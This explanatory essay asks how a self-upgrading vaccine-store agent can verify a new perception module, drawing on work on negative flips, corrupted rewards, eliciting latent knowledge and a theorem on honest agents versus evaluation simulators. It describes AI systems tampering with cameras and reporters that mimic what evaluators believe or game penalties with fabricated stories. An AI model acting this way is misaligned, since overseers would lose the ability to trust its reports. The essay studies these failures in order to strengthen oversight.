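The builders of the vaccine store can run the old and new encoders on the same signals and list every case where the encoders disagree. The list includes both improvements and faults, without distinguishing between them.

### What a disagreement rate can show

Suppose each module answers one yes-or-no question, whether the store is too warm. The old module is right 95% of the time and the new one 99%, and their errors are independent. The new module corrects the old one on 4.95% of inputs (0.05 × 0.99) and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 0.95% (0.95 × 0.01). The two therefore disagree on 5.9% of inputs, and about 84% of those disagreements are corrections.

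Now suppose the new module also has a blind spot. It always fails on 1% of inputs, such as recordings of a warm, dark store, and performs as before on the rest.

| Old module | New module | Share of inputs, no blind spot | Share of inputs, with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 94.05% | 93.11% |
| Wrong | Right (correction) | 4.95% | 4.90% |
| Right | Wrong (corruption) | 0.95% | 1.89% |
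| Wrong | Wrong | 0.05% | 0.10% |

Disagreement rises only to about 6.8%, and the new module is still right about 98% of the time. It would pass any test that compares its average accuracy with the old module's, even though it now fails whenever the store is warm and dark.

The builders can still use the list of disagreements to decide where to look. The blind spot covers 1% of all inputs but accounts for 14% of the disagreements. Fifty random recordings would probably include none from the blind spot, while fifty random disagreements would include about seven. The list omits cases in which both modules are wrong, because then they agree. Such cases are rare if the errors are independent, but two modules trained on the same faulty labels will share many of their mistakes.

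Once the agent knows where the two modules disagree, it still has to determine which one is right. If it always trusted the old module, it would be only as accurate as that module, and if it always trusted the new one, it would have the new module's blind spot.

When an update turns a right answer into a wrong one, researchers call it a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all inputs that flip this way, so the rate in the example is 0.95% without the blind spot and 1.89% with it. Negative flips can happen even when the design stays the same. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports earlier findings that two models with different random starting points, but otherwise the same, can differ in this way on many inputs.

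Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of negative flips in five updates of open language models. The updates had raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. The candidate signs included the new model's confidence in its answer and measures of how far its outputs or internal representations had moved from the old model's. No sign worked best for every task and update, and combining them rarely helped.

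On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence identified negative flips with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly, and selecting those requires an answer key. Across all questions, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.63, probably because the old model had also failed many of the questions the new one was unsure about. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that some flips come with high confidence, for example when a model relies on a misleading correlation.

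Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This helps only if the new errors it prevents outnumber the corrections it undoes. One of three cases they describe had a clear net gain of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems, on a 164-problem programming benchmark.

### Evidence from outside both modules

Even a mediocre check can settle a disagreement between the modules if its errors have different causes from theirs. Suppose a technician using a cheap thermometer answers the question correctly 90% of the time, which is less often than either module. Without the blind spot, the new module is right in 84% of disagreements. That rises to 98% when the technician's reading supports it and falls to 37% when the reading supports the old module, which is then more likely to be right.

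The calculation depends on knowing something about how the check fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent needs such knowledge. In its model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. For any set of true rewards and corruption function, there is a second world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to offset this. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, but a state with a high true reward in one has a low true reward in the other.

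"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" shows that if any corruption is possible, an agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy, however much it observes. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The robot might suspect the shower reward, but it could equally suspect the reward it gets for baking cakes.

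The robot can observe the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. An agent that judges a new encoder by that encoder's own readings has the same problem. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from other states, for instance through stories or a person's evaluation. For each reward, it needs observations from either one state known to be safe or more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt. If at most one is corrupt, three states are enough, because the correct observations form a majority.

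Satellite navigation uses the same arithmetic. A receiver has four unknowns, its position in three dimensions and its clock error, so it needs four satellites to calculate them. According to the European Space Agency's article *RAIM* (2011), a fifth satellite lets the receiver warn that something is wrong, and a sixth lets it exclude the faulty one. This assumes that only one satellite fails at a time, which becomes more doubtful when more satellites are in view.

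Voting can discard the correct reading when several sensors fail together. Airbus A321 aircraft have three sensors for the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the software discards a reading that differs from the other two. On one flight, Pen Test Partners reports, two sensors stuck at the same wrong angle, so the software discarded the only valid reading. A single cause can make several sensors fail at once. Before an A320 accident in 2008, water entered two of these sensors during rinsing and froze in flight three days later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In the vaccine store, two thermometers in the same patch of sun would outvote a camera that was right. Agreement between the old and new encoders isn't independent confirmation either if both rely on one thermometer.

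The builders can create a known state instead of waiting for a fault. They heat an empty store to 10 °C with the lights off and check the new module's reading. The swap fails this test at once. But somebody still has to confirm that the heater worked, and a staged case may differ from a real one. If a technician is in the picture during every test, the module may learn to recognize a warm store only when a technician is present. Some conditions are also too dangerous or expensive to stage.

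Testing on stored recordings with known answers takes less work than checking a random sample, and the builders can choose the cases that matter. A module that fails on 1% of warm-store recordings would get 300 out of 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 300 is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. If warm stores make up one recording in a hundred, a random sample would need about 30,000 recordings to include 300 of them.

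Stored recordings lose their value as a test when an agent uses them to choose among many candidate modules. A module that misreads 2% of warm stores has a 13% chance of passing a test of 100 recordings. If the agent tries twenty such modules with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. The builders therefore need some recordings that the agent never sees. Once the sensors change, the old recordings can't test the new module.

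Which cases to include depends on the goal. Alpman and Altun found that translations that fit ordinary sentences better on average could make the probes perform worse. An average over ordinary nights could mislead the builders in the same way. They can test warm, frozen and brightly lit stores separately, and set a stricter limit where an error would do more harm. They should check both the agent's decisions and whether a new probe can find the temperature.

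Fixed cases also miss faults the agent would seek out. To find these, the builders can let the planner search a simulated store for the states the new module scores highest, then check those states against the simulator's true temperatures. With the rotated encoder, the planner would soon turn up the lights in a warm room. The search finds only faults the simulator can represent, and all these tests require someone to have thought of the right quantity to check.

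### When people can't check the answer

People can notice problems that no test anticipated, but they too judge by what they see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, people rate the forecasts, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. Some highly rated plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

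The predictor has to represent the tampering in some form to forecast the video correctly. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is to train a system to report what it represents about things that people can't observe. In the vault example, this means adding a reporter that reads the predictor's representations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious way to train the reporter, on easy cases where people are sure of the answers, would reward two quite different reporters equally. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data lacks those cases because nobody could label them. If people make mistakes in the labels, the human simulator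 scores higher because it reproduces the mistakes.

Staging known outcomes makes it easier to tell a corrected reading from a corrupted one. A person could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that would fool an observer, and then supply the true labels. Those labels would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter could imitate a better observer, one who checks for every trick a person might think of. Such a reporter would still miss a plan that relies on physics nobody knows.

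People could use AI assistants to learn the relevant physics, though training a predictor might produce this knowledge with fewer resources than any process that explains it. In the worst case, the best predictive model contains nothing that people would recognize as a diamond, and they again can't supply labels. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to depend on adding more and more of them to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

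### Honest answers and acceptable answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what, with separate nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward.

In the running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. One day it learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If developers check its answers against a different station, a capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is. So an agent can handle a corrupted reading well if it knows about the fault and its reward doesn't depend on that reading. If the developers used the jammed gauge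 to check its answers, the agent would earn the most reward by continuing to report no wind.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer the evaluator will believe. They prove two results about whether training produces honest agents or evaluation simulators.

The first concerns an evaluator whose mistakes during training are predictable. Every agent that maximizes its reward is then an evaluation simulator, because repeating a predictable mistake earns more reward than correcting it. For example, a reader trained on the old thermometer's labels does best by copying the error the thermometer makes in the sun.

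The second result assumes perfect feedback. Suppose the builders train the reader only on cloudy days, when the thermometer is exactly right. A reader that gives the room's temperature and a reader that predicts the thermometer both get full marks. On the first sunny afternoon, one gives 4 °C and the other 7 °C. The general proof has the same structure:

1. One possible goal is to give the most probable true value, and another is to match the evaluator.
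2. If the evaluator is never wrong in training, the same behavior is best for both goals in every training situation.
3. An agent with either goal therefore earns the maximum reward, and a training method that is indifferent between such agents may produce either one.
4. If the evaluator is wrong in some situation outside the training, the two agents give different answers there.

Therefore, no training method that relies only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. More cloudy days would not separate these two readers. A single sunny afternoon with a reliable label would, but the same argument applies to whatever situations the evaluator still gets wrong.

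### How much the theorem rules out

The result depends on training not favoring one agent over another that performs equally well. In practice, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, reaches some solutions more easily than others, and it might favor honest ones. Christiano and colleagues think that translating what the predictor already represents is plausibly the most natural solution, but they found no argument that training would always reach it.

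Two other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be for an agent that rebuilds its perception. The first is that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning. The second is that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. A swapped encoder breaks the second assumption, because the agent would report 4 °C in a warm store and believe it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes, and so rejects their accurate calls. The referee is honest but still gets the decision wrong, so training an agent to be honest doesn't replace testing its perception.

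Access to a network's internals could make it possible to distinguish two agents that behave alike. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties for reporters that work in suspicious ways, and for each one they describe a case in which it could fail.

| Penalty on the reporter | Why it might favor honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary | The predictor's model is so large that the dictionary is more complex |
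| Using variables computed late | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | A thief first rigs the camera and steals only if nobody can notice, so what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Inconsistent answers | A simulator reports tampering only when it is visible, even in two nearly identical situations | The reporter learns to make its answers look consistent |

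For the vaccine agent, the second penalty would favor a reader that uses the predicted room temperature over one that waits for the predicted thermometer signal. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

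These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, because they want one that still works for AI far more capable than people. The builders of a vaccine store could reasonably accept a lower standard.

The theorem gives no probabilities either, and it doesn't rule out a method that produces an honest agent 999 times in 1,000. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to make an honest agent more likely. The method trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and then asks for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. No real evaluator is ideal, so the model has to extrapolate to one, which could work but isn't guaranteed to.

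Small risks add up when an agent rebuilds itself often. If each upgrade had an independent 1% chance of producing a perception module that satisfies its evaluator without reading its inputs correctly, the chance of this happening at least once over 50 upgrades would be 39%. An outside test that caught 90% of these modules would reduce that chance to about 5%.

### Asking the builders

An agent that can't settle a disagreement could ask its builders, but after a change of ontology it may no longer recognize them. Designers could avoid this by giving the builders a fixed channel, such as cryptographically signed messages, which the agent can verify without any encoder. The agent would then obey whoever holds the key, so the key is a proxy for the builders just as the thermometer is for the room. The agent's questions to the builders also need protection. If the swapped encoder supplies the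 description, the builders will read that the store is at 4 °C and approve the upgrade, so they need to see the thermometer's own display.

People also can't answer every question. At one reading a minute, a disagreement rate of 5.9% would produce 85 questions a day. The agent can reserve most of its questions for cases where the answer would change what it does. Many vaccines can be stored safely between 2 and 8 °C. If one module reads 7 °C and the other 4 °C, the agent can cool the store by 1 °C, which brings it to 6 or 3 °C, both of which are safe. If they read 10 and 4 °C, the agent has to cool the store by exactly 2 °C to be safe under both readings, which leaves no margin for error. If they differ by more than 6 °C, no setting is safe under both readings, and somebody has to go and look.

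Observation can't settle some questions, such as whether carbon-14 counts toward the diamond agent's goal, because the answer is a choice about what to value. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and ask only for honest answers to clear questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They argue that this may be enough to use a powerful AI safely.

An agent can sometimes act well while a question of value stays open. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14, so the diamond agent could use ordinary carbon and lose almost nothing by waiting for an answer. Waiting may do more harm in the vaccine agent's case, because vials keep getting weaker. Suppose its new encoder can detect that a vial has lost a tenth of its strength, while the old encoder recorded the same vial as good. Laboratory tests can confirm the loss, and the agent can estimate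 how many patients would be left unprotected by using or discarding such vials. But people should decide whether to discard them when there are too few doses.
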